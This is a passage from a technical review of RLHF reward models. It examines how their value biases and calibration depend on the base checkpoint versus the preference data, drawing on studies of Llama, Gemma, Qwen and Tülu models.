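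A second dictionary, which covers five moral concepts, gave less clear results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative prompts. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher as answers to both the greatest and the worst thing, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a value. Christian and colleagues chose agency and communion for the rest of their study because that result was clear, so the difference they studied may be larger than most differences between these families.

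### The same split in the language models

If the reward models inherited this split, it should also appear in the language models they started from. The researchers gave the same prompts to Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and compared the log-probabilities of 82 agency and communion nouns that are in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it existed before any instruction tuning.

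They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The starting point is a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The policy that achieves the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

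$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, leaving only the implicit reward from DPO. The algebra also works if neither model was trained from the other, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the other model might write. With Gemma as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and Llama as $\pi$, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

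In practice, the raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever choose. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ for its probability under Llama, the mixture-weighted score is

$$S = \frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Some invented probabilities show the effect of the weighting:

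| Token | $p$ (Gemma) | $q$ (Llama) | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.0000001 | 11.51 | 0.0000006 |

The log ratio alone would make the code fragment the clearest sign of how the models differ, even though Llama would produce it only once in ten million answers. The weighting reduces the fragment's score almost to zero.

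To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". They compared the fine-tuned model with the original using eight candidate scores. On held-out prompts in the same format, the mixture-weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten. Weighting by the fine-tuned model's probability alone worked as well, but the mixture has the advantage of treating both models alike, so swapping them only changes the score's sign.

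For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, above only the asterisks that mark bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. Larger models may hold these values more strongly, but part of the growth may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time. If Gemma's probability for that word falls from 1% to 0.01%, the word's score rises from 0.53 to 1.20, even though only about one in a hundred of Gemma's answers changes. A larger Gemma model that almost always answers "Love" would produce a bigger gap for this reason alone.

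### Training both families on the same data

For the last step, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference data and settings for both. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The preference data was either about 77,000 pairs from Skywork or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

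In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models in agency and communion was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stabilised without closing. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its ranking of "choice" and lowering "neighbors" and "volunteers", and the Llama-based one raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "decision". The gap probably stopped narrowing because few preference pairs depend on the contrast between agency and communion.

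The final gap also shrank as the preference dataset grew, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it. Every model went through its data twice, so a larger dataset also meant longer training, from about 1,600 steps to about 13,000. The plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that longer training on the same pairs would not have been enough. The 100,000 figure is rough because each point represents one run from each base model, with no repeats to measure chance variation.

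The 100,000-pair threshold did not hold for a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. A gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified-Feedback. So a developer can't assume that 100,000 pairs will remove the difference between any two base models.

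Generalizable Reward Models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their text loss may have preserved the bias along with more useful features. But Yang and colleagues trained these models with a different recipe and data mixture. Christian and colleagues did not train ordinary reward models on the same pairs for comparison, and they call for more targeted experiments before attributing the gap to the text loss.

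The individual top-scoring tokens showed a less clear pattern than the averages. At the end of the Skywork runs, the Gemma-based model's top five tokens included "Wonder", "Possibility" and "sonder", a word for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model's top five included ".SUCCESS", "groot" and "LOVE", which was not in the Gemma-based model's top five. The top token for Qwen was a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word familiar from software licences. The evidence for inheritance comes from the average ranks of many words, and a single surprising token is a poor guide to a model's values.

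### Whether the source is pretraining

The title of the 2026 paper claims that reward models inherit value biases and that these biases come from pretraining. The training runs strongly support the first claim. Both reward models were trained with the same data, loss and settings, so the starting checkpoint must have caused most of the difference between them.

The evidence for pretraining is less direct. All the runs began with instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning could have strengthened or weakened an existing leaning. The log-probabilities show that the split existed before instruction tuning, but not how much of the reward models' gap it explains. Training reward models from the pretrained-only versions of the same two models would help to measure this, and at 2 or 3 billion parameters it would take fairly little compute.

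Llama and Gemma differ in size and vocabulary as well as pretraining text. This study did not vary the pretraining data alone, whereas Sellam and colleagues did so by swapping pronouns in BERT's training text. The results therefore can't show whether Llama's leaning towards agency comes from, say, a larger share of American web pages.

Christian and colleagues reply to some of these objections. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the difference appears in all 21 pairings of language models. They also compared the families only on words or tokens that both could score. Chance in a single pretraining run is also an unlikely explanation, because it would not normally produce the same difference across several releases and sizes. This last reply is persuasive, although models in one family share much of their training, so the 21 pairings are far from independent tests.

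Using one-word answers is harder to defend. A reward model normally scores paragraphs, and its scores for isolated tokens may reflect grammar, formatting or familiarity. The researchers note that their results held across 54 prompts, but most of these are close paraphrases. They also cite the 2025 study, in which Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring sequences of several tokens and saw similar patterns. But Christian and colleagues ran the searches for two- and three-token answers on a single Gemma-based model, so those results can't show whether Llama-based models differ. Many of the winning sequences were also ungrammatical or full of emojis. A more realistic test would have both reward models score full answers to a question such as whether to move abroad for a job or stay near family.

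LoRA could also have made the bias look more durable than it would be under full training. In Salman and colleagues' image classifiers, a planted bias was weaker after full retraining than when only the last layer changed. LoRA is between the two, since it can affect every layer but restricts how the weights change.

Comparing model families also cannot reveal a bias they share. The 2025 study found one possible shared bias, toward common words. After adjusting for the emotional tone of words, the researchers found that more common words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten reward models when the question was about the worst thing ever, in five when it asked about the "greatest", and in two when it asked about the "best". Language models learn in pretraining to give common words higher probabilities, and the researchers suspect that some of this carries over into the rewards. Both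 families would inherit such a bias, so comparing Llama with Gemma would miss most of it.

### Preference data as the rival source

Preference data, the other obvious source of bias, may explain what two reward models trained on identical data have in common, though not why they differ. For example, both small reward models in the 2025 study gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suggest that preference data contain such words mostly in unsafe responses that labellers rejected. A reward model could then learn to penalise the words themselves, whatever the question.

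Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how reward models pick up shortcuts like this. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same preference data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They then calculated

$$M = \bar{P}_{\text{in}} - \bar{P}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\bar{P}_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability of the correct choice among models that trained on the pair and $\bar{P}_{\text{out}}$ is the average among models that did not. If these are 0.9 and 0.4, then $M$ is 0.5. The models' general rules would have led them to the wrong answer, and they got it right by memorising the pair.

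On unseen pairs, the reward models did well when people had preferred the longer response or the one that complied with the request. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the reward models usually had to memorise the pair to get it right. In one of the two datasets, the responses came from 21 different language models, and the best predictor of the reward models' performance was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to reward the style of popular chat models.

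These shortcuts probably come largely from the preference data, but the experiment can't rule out the starting checkpoint as a source, because every model in the main experiment started from Llama 3.2 1B and a smaller check used the 3B version. Llama could already have favoured long answers, and the preference data could have reinforced that bias or failed to correct it. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causes. Fein and colleagues found a reversed length bias in several newer reward models, which gives more reason to suspect the data.

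Preference data also contain more evidence about length and refusals than about love and freedom. Nearly every pair of responses differs in length, so training on preference data can easily create or correct a bias towards long answers. Far fewer pairs involve a choice between individual freedom and relationships. The checkpoint and the data can therefore both have a strong influence on the reward model, but on different features.

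### Political leanings and survey opinions

Political bias is harder to trace to the base model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The models differed in preference data, size and base model, so we can't tell much from this result alone about where the bias came from.

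The researchers then trained reward models solely to distinguish true statements from false ones. They started from pretrained-only Pythia models of three sizes and used four datasets, on subjects such as school science and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the few examples with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward models still favoured left-leaning statements, usually more strongly in larger models.

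Wording might have caused this lean if, for instance, false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. The classifier showed the same lean on one dataset, so wording may explain the result there. On the other three, its results had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean.

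Pythia's pretraining is a plausible source of the left lean because the reward models' training data contained almost no politics. Fulay and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the question open. The lean was strongest on labour unions and reversed on taxes and the death penalty, which fits poorly with the alternative explanation that left-leaning statements agree more often with established facts. However, all 12 combinations used Pythia, so there was no other model family to compare. Fulay and colleagues also cite earlier research in which pretrained-only language models tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning. A reward model may therefore use associations from pretraining without sharing the opinions its base model would express.

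Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. She turned each model's scores for the possible answers $c$ to a question $q$ into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

She then measured how close these were to the shares of people who chose each answer. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

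The seven models had several different base models, including DeBERTa and Pythia, so a quirk of one family can't explain their agreement. Shared preference data might explain some of it, since OpenAssistant trained three of the seven. Web text that all the base models saw in pretraining might also explain some. The measure may contribute too, because when a reward model's scores for the answers are close together, the formula gives every answer nearly the same probability. That will best match whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, even if the reward model has no leaning.

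Stereotyping varied more from model to model. On a test that offered a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown", two models tended to choose the stereotype and two others "unknown". Elle also added descriptions of a person to the prompt, such as the person's sex, to see whether this would move the reward model towards that group's opinions. The effects were small and unreliable, so a developer can't count on a prompt to correct a bias, whatever its source.

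### Value trade-offs in policies

None of these studies trained a policy against reward models from different families to see whether their values carry over. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, offer related evidence from policies. They used a test that psychologists designed for people. Someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, and the speaker thinks it deserves, say, one star out of five. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fit a formula for the value of each option $u$:

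$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three parts stand for giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have the right balance of honesty and kindness. The weights $\omega$ show how a model trades them off.

They tracked these weights through eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data generally led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings than the UltraFeedback data did. But the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted to the end, much as the gap between Llama and Gemma did in the reward model runs.

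In Murthy and colleagues' comparison between datasets, the four runs that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO could understate how much the preference data matter. All four used the same public reward model, which its developers had trained on parts of both datasets.

The two sets of results also differ on Qwen. In Christian and colleagues' runs, the Qwen-based reward model favoured words about relationships more than the Llama-based one did. In the cake test, Qwen put more weight than Llama on accurate information and generally less on the listener's feelings. These results don't directly conflict, because the models differed in size and one study tested reward models while the other tested policies. But a reward model that ranks "family" above "success" will not necessarily reward kindness over honesty.

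## Evidence on calibration

A value bias changes which of two responses a reward model scores higher. Calibration concerns the size of the gap between the scores. Researchers use the word for several properties that are easy to confuse:

- Preference probabilities match how often people make each choice.
- Equally good answers get similar scores. "Red" and "green" are both colours of the rainbow, so the gap between them should be small.
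- Confident wording does not raise the score by itself. If the question is about Australia's capital, "It is definitely Sydney" should score no higher than "It may be Sydney".

A reward model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant one 70% of the time. A reward model that assigns that choice a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated about the labellers, but a policy trained on its scores will learn to sound certain.

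### Preference probabilities

In 2022, Bai and colleagues measured how often people agreed with their reward models at each score gap. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the score gaps implied.

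The reward models' accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. This is weak evidence of poor calibration, because two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model is often wrong about such pairs. All these models had gone through preference model pretraining, so their calibration curves can't show how the starting checkpoint affected calibration.

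No published study appears to compare the calibration of reward models trained from the pretrained-only, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one language model. The closest is *RewardUQ* (2026), which trained reward models from general-purpose Qwen3 models and from Qwen3 models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* had already turned into reward models. It used three preference datasets and four methods of estimating each score's uncertainty.

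Calibration error on RewardBench was typically below 0.10 with either starting checkpoint. Starting from the Skywork checkpoint mainly improved accuracy and the share of pairs that the model ranked both correctly and confidently. The benefit was largest for methods that froze the language model and trained only a new head, because these methods depend most on the features already in the checkpoint.

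However, the researchers had rejected training settings that gave a calibration error above 0.05 on validation data. The results therefore show that a developer who screens settings this way can get reasonable calibration from either starting point. They don't show that calibration would be equal without the screening.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of public reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties category. They converted the scores of the four responses to each prompt into probabilities of being the best, using the formula that Elle used for survey answers. If the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 0, the first response gets a probability of 0.76. Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to be better calibrated, though the two rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest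 for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in the first two, while a single mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong. They did not group the models by starting checkpoint.

Benchmarks like this one label answers as right or wrong, but reward models often learn from people who disagree with each other. A reward model that predicts those people's judgments well could therefore look under-confident on such a benchmark.

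Measured calibration also depends on how it is calculated. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes a problem with sorting pairs by the probability that the model gives to the chosen response. People picked that response in every pair, so the observed frequency is always 100%, and any prediction below 100% counts as an error. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by counting each pair in both orders.

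The same 2024 study found that adding wrong labels to the UltraFeedback preference data lowered calibration error on RewardBench. Noisy labels probably stop a model from learning large score gaps. Two reward models can therefore differ in calibration because of their labels, and the better-calibrated one may have been trained on the worse labels.

Reward training can also greatly improve the starting model's calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that give a probability to each possible quality rating. On RewardBench, the calibration error was 26.7% for the baseline (Qwen2.5 32B), 10.6% for the trained reward model, and 5.2% for a version with an extra training method. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9% across the same three models. This probably explains part of the improvement in calibration, because a model that is nearly always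 confident is less overconfident when it is right more often.

### Margins between equally good answers

Malik and colleagues describe the Ties category of RewardBench 2 as a test of whether a reward model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. The scoring has two parts, which invented scores for the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" can illustrate:

| Reward model | "Red" | "Green" | "Violet" | "Brown" (wrong) | Spread among correct answers | Gap between "violet" and "brown" |
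|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Both models get credit for accuracy, but only model A also gets credit for its margins, because its gap is larger than its spread. If model B were used in reinforcement learning, changing "violet" to "red" would raise a policy's reward five times as much as changing "brown" to "violet", so the policy might learn to answer "red" every time.

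Like accuracy, the Ties score stays the same if all of a model's scores are multiplied by ten, so it does not measure preference probabilities.

The starting checkpoint and the preference data both had large effects on Ties scores:

| Starting checkpoint | Tülu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | not reported | not reported | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
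| Tülu 3 after DPO | 49.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 51.2 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained-only | not reported | not reported | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets, those that started from the pretrained-only checkpoint scored lowest in both the Llama and Qwen families. Those that started from the Instruct version scored 22.3 points higher for Llama and 16.5 points higher for Qwen. Tuning after pretraining may teach a model to treat different correct answers alike, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

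The stages within Tülu had no consistent effect. DPO raised the score by 3.4 points with both datasets but lowered it by 7.0 with the Tülu pairs alone. The category has only 102 prompts, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

Preference data changed Qwen Instruct's score even more than instruction tuning did. It scored 62.4 when trained on one dataset, 56.0 on the other and 87.6 on both, and Malik and colleagues don't explain the jump. The number of training passes and the learning rate also affected scores. With the Tülu pairs alone, Qwen Instruct scored 47.5 after one pass, 62.4 after two and 58.5 after three. After three passes over the same pairs, the reward model that started from Tülu SFT scored 58.2 with one learning rate and 31.1 with a higher one.

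The advantage of Qwen over Llama also disappears in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, which were all trained on the same 26 million pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 81.2 on Ties and the Qwen3 version 72.9, while the smaller Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B versions scored almost the same, at 67.7 and 67.4. A model family's Ties score in one experiment therefore does not reliably predict its score with other data or in its next generation.

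### A preference for confident wording

Language models can state how sure they are, for instance by ending an answer with "Confidence: 9 out of 10". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF tends to make these statements overconfident. It traced the problem to reward models used with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These reward models favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the response.

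Two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C, reduced the policies' calibration error while keeping performance close to that of ordinary PPO. PPO-M includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that the model learns to match stated confidence to quality. PPO-C adjusts each reward during reinforcement learning based on how it compares with a running average of past rewards. The success of PPO-M suggests that suitable training data can at least weaken the preference for confidence, wherever it came from.

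This fits the confident errors that Bai and colleagues' reward model made. It also fits Fein and colleagues' finding that all five of their reward models gave lower scores to responses that expressed doubt, including the three models that differed only in their starting checkpoint.

Changing the checkpoint evidently does not remove this preference. It could come from labellers who like confident answers, or from something all the checkpoints learned in earlier training. Training from one checkpoint on two sets of labels, one of which rewards honest doubt, would help separate these causes.

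### Calibration loss in instruction-tuned language models

There is much more evidence about the language models from which reward models start. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They compared the probability each model gave to every option with how often that option was correct. Because instruction tuning usually introduces a chat format, they tested the tuned models both with and without it. The table gives expected calibration error:

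| Model | Pretrained-only | Tuned, without chat format | Tuned, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised calibration error by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy improved by 3.7 points, but the models' estimates of how often they were right got worse.

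In another test, closer to a reward model's task, the researchers showed each model an answer and measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true. The average error was 0.096 for the pretrained-only versions and 0.288 for the tuned versions in chat format.

The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when the user supplied it. This may matter less for reward models, which normally read every response in the assistant's position. If that position raised both scores in a pair by the same amount, the difference between them would stay the same.

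A team choosing a starting checkpoint will seldom find calibration figures in the developer's report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of calibration when models wrote short factual answers. They tested checkpoints of Olmo2, an open model, from several stages of its later training, and all were worse calibrated than the pretrained-only version. They then used pretrained-only models to correct the tuned models' confidence. The tuned model writes an answer, the pretrained-only model reads it, and the average probability that the pretrained-only model gives to the answer's tokens is used as the confidence in that answer.

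For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this reduced calibration error on a set of trivia questions from 0.173 to 0.031. Across five datasets and three model families, error was on average 42.9% lower than with the best other methods that need no labelled answers. Large errors remained on some harder datasets, including one where the same Llama model's error fell from 0.526 to 0.296.

A second version trains a linear layer to convert the tuned model's last internal state into the state the pretrained-only model would have had. It then applies the pretrained-only model's output layer, so it does not need to run that whole model. This reduced the error by 35.3% on average, nearly as much as the full method. Much of the information needed for good calibration therefore survives tuning in a form a linear layer can extract.

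### Whether a reward model inherits the loss

These results may not justify starting a reward model from a pretrained-only checkpoint to preserve its calibration. A language model's probabilities come from its output layer, which developers replace with a reward head. Preference learning then fits the new head to labels using the Bradley–Terry loss, which penalises over-confidence.

To see how, suppose that training can only stretch or shrink all the score gaps by a common factor. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the gap between the first and second response, $p_i$ the predicted probability that people prefer the first, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the labeller chose it and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when

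$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,d_i = 0$$

If all the gaps are too large, the sum is positive and training shrinks the gaps. So even if the checkpoint's internal states spread the initial scores far too widely, the head can correct this with smaller weights.

In *BaseCal*, Tan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which uses labelled answers to fit a single number that rescales a model's confidence. It gave a lower error than both of their own methods in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. A reward model has many labels to learn from, so it should not need a well-calibrated starting checkpoint to get its overall scale right. Developers can also fit a similar correction after preference learning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer for uses that depend on confidence, such as safety checks.

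An error of scale is also fairly easy to manage in reinforcement learning, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient, which developers tune anyway.

The starting checkpoint could still affect calibration in ways that rescaling the rewards does not fix, because the features a reward model starts with partly determine which kinds of pairs it treats alike. Suppose a reward model scores one response 2 points above the other in each of 1,000 pairs, and so predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. In half the pairs that response is more accurate, and people choose it 96% of the time. In the other half it is only more polished, and people choose it 80% of the time. The average is 88%, so the reliability curve looks perfect, although the model is under-confident about accuracy and over-confident about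 polish. The over-confidence will matter increasingly if a policy learns to produce polished responses.

Earlier training on the same preference data is another possible source of error. The Tülu DPO checkpoint had already trained on the Tülu pairs that Malik and colleagues used for their reward models. A reward model that starts from this checkpoint may fit those pairs too easily and learn to produce reward gaps that are too large on new pairs. A fair comparison of SFT and DPO starts would require preference data that neither checkpoint was trained on.

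The Ties results also give little reason to favour pretrained-only checkpoints. These are usually the best-calibrated language models, but the reward models trained from them had the lowest Ties scores in both families. Ties does not measure probabilities, so the low scores do not show that these reward models had poor preference calibration.

Researchers could test this directly by training reward models from the five Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints on new preference data, with several random seeds for each. Several people should label each test pair to show whether agreement is nearer 60% or 95%. The researchers could measure calibration before and after fitting one scale factor to each reward model on separate data. If the scale factors removed the differences between checkpoints, the checkpoint would have affected only the scale. If differences remained, the researchers could look for the kinds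 of pairs responsible, including right and wrong answers written with and without expressions of doubt. They could also repeat the measurements on responses selected by best-of-n, because good calibration on ordinary pairs may not hold for responses chosen for their high scores.

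## When the reward model and the policy start from different checkpoints

A developer using reinforcement learning chooses starting checkpoints for the reward model and the policy, and the best choice for the reward model may depend on the choice for the policy. Meta argued for matching them in *Llama 2* (2023). It started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both would have the same knowledge, arguing that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations.

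Suppose the policy gives the date of a minor battle. A reward model that never learned the date can only judge whether the answer sounds right, and a confident invention sounds as good as the truth. Matching the checkpoints helps only if the reward model keeps the chat model's knowledge through preference learning and uses it when scoring. This isn't guaranteed, since WorldPM lost much of its ability to find factual errors at that stage. Labellers who don't check dates can also teach a reward model to favour invented ones, even when it knows the right date. Meta's argument requires only that the reward model know at least as much as the policy, so it could equally be a larger model from another family. Meta did not support the argument with an experiment.

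A recent experiment supports part of the reasoning. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. In some runs, the researchers chose which answers to accept by sampling 32 answers to each question from the policy before training. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. If not, only abstaining earned a reward.

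On new questions, these policies scored on average 0.2 points out of 100 below policies trained with the real answers. A grader with no more knowledge than the policy could therefore still teach it when to abstain. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has far more knowledge, as the judge added 2.0 points. The vote worked worst for Qwen on one set of trivia questions, where the policy trained with it scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the real answers. Qwen often gave wrong answers with high confidence on these questions, and a grader made from its own answers repeated its mistakes.

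### Seventeen runs with one policy

Malik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on matching starting checkpoints. They used PPO to train the Tülu 3 SFT policy separately against each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on their nine tasks. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the same SFT model. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so scores in the last two columns are comparable only within a column.

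| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, after SFT or reinforcement learning | Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
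| Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu pairs with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones were the best at picking responses but among the worst at training the policy. The nine sound Tülu-based models all brought the policy to nearly the same level, although their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. The Tülu 3 DPO model scores at about that level, with 60.3.

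Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's starting checkpoint. With the Tülu pairs, one pass and the same learning rate, the policy scored 56.4 using the Llama-based reward model, and 59.5 and 60.3 using two Tülu-based ones. With both datasets, it scored 54.5 and 55.8 using two Llama-based models, and 60.4 using a Tülu-based one. These gaps are several times larger than the differences between repeated runs, and they remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty.

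The two starting checkpoints don't have to match exactly. Two of the reward models started from the final Tülu checkpoint and still brought the SFT policy to 59.8 and 59.9. But sharing a pretrained model was evidently not enough, since Llama Instruct shares Tülu's pretraining run.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the policy's own lineage. That is a broad rule to draw from one policy, one algorithm and three mismatched reward models. All 17 reward models also shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers complicates the training code. The experiments therefore didn't test reward models built on Qwen or Gemma.

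The three Llama-based models might also just be poor reward models for any policy. Researchers could test this by training both a Tülu policy and a Llama Instruct policy against both kinds of reward model. If lineage matters, each policy should do better with reward models from its own lineage, but if the Llama-based models are simply poor, both policies should do worse with them. No published study appears to have run this test.

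### How best-of-n and reinforcement learning can disagree

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a policy is likely to write:

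$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\right]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled from the policy $\pi$.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. One reward model scores the correct and wrong answers 0.52 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.90 and 0.10. In best-of-n, both pick the correct answer whenever it is among the samples. But the variance of the reward across the policy's answers is 0.000084 with the first model and 0.134 with the second, 1,600 times as large. Razin and colleagues proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a set amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. That minimum is about 12 times as long with the first reward model.

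Scaling up all the scores would also raise the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The comparison then shows how much of its range each reward model uses to separate this policy's responses. Another policy writes different responses, which the same reward model may separate well. Razin and colleagues proved that the better of two reward models for training one policy can therefore be the worse one for training another.

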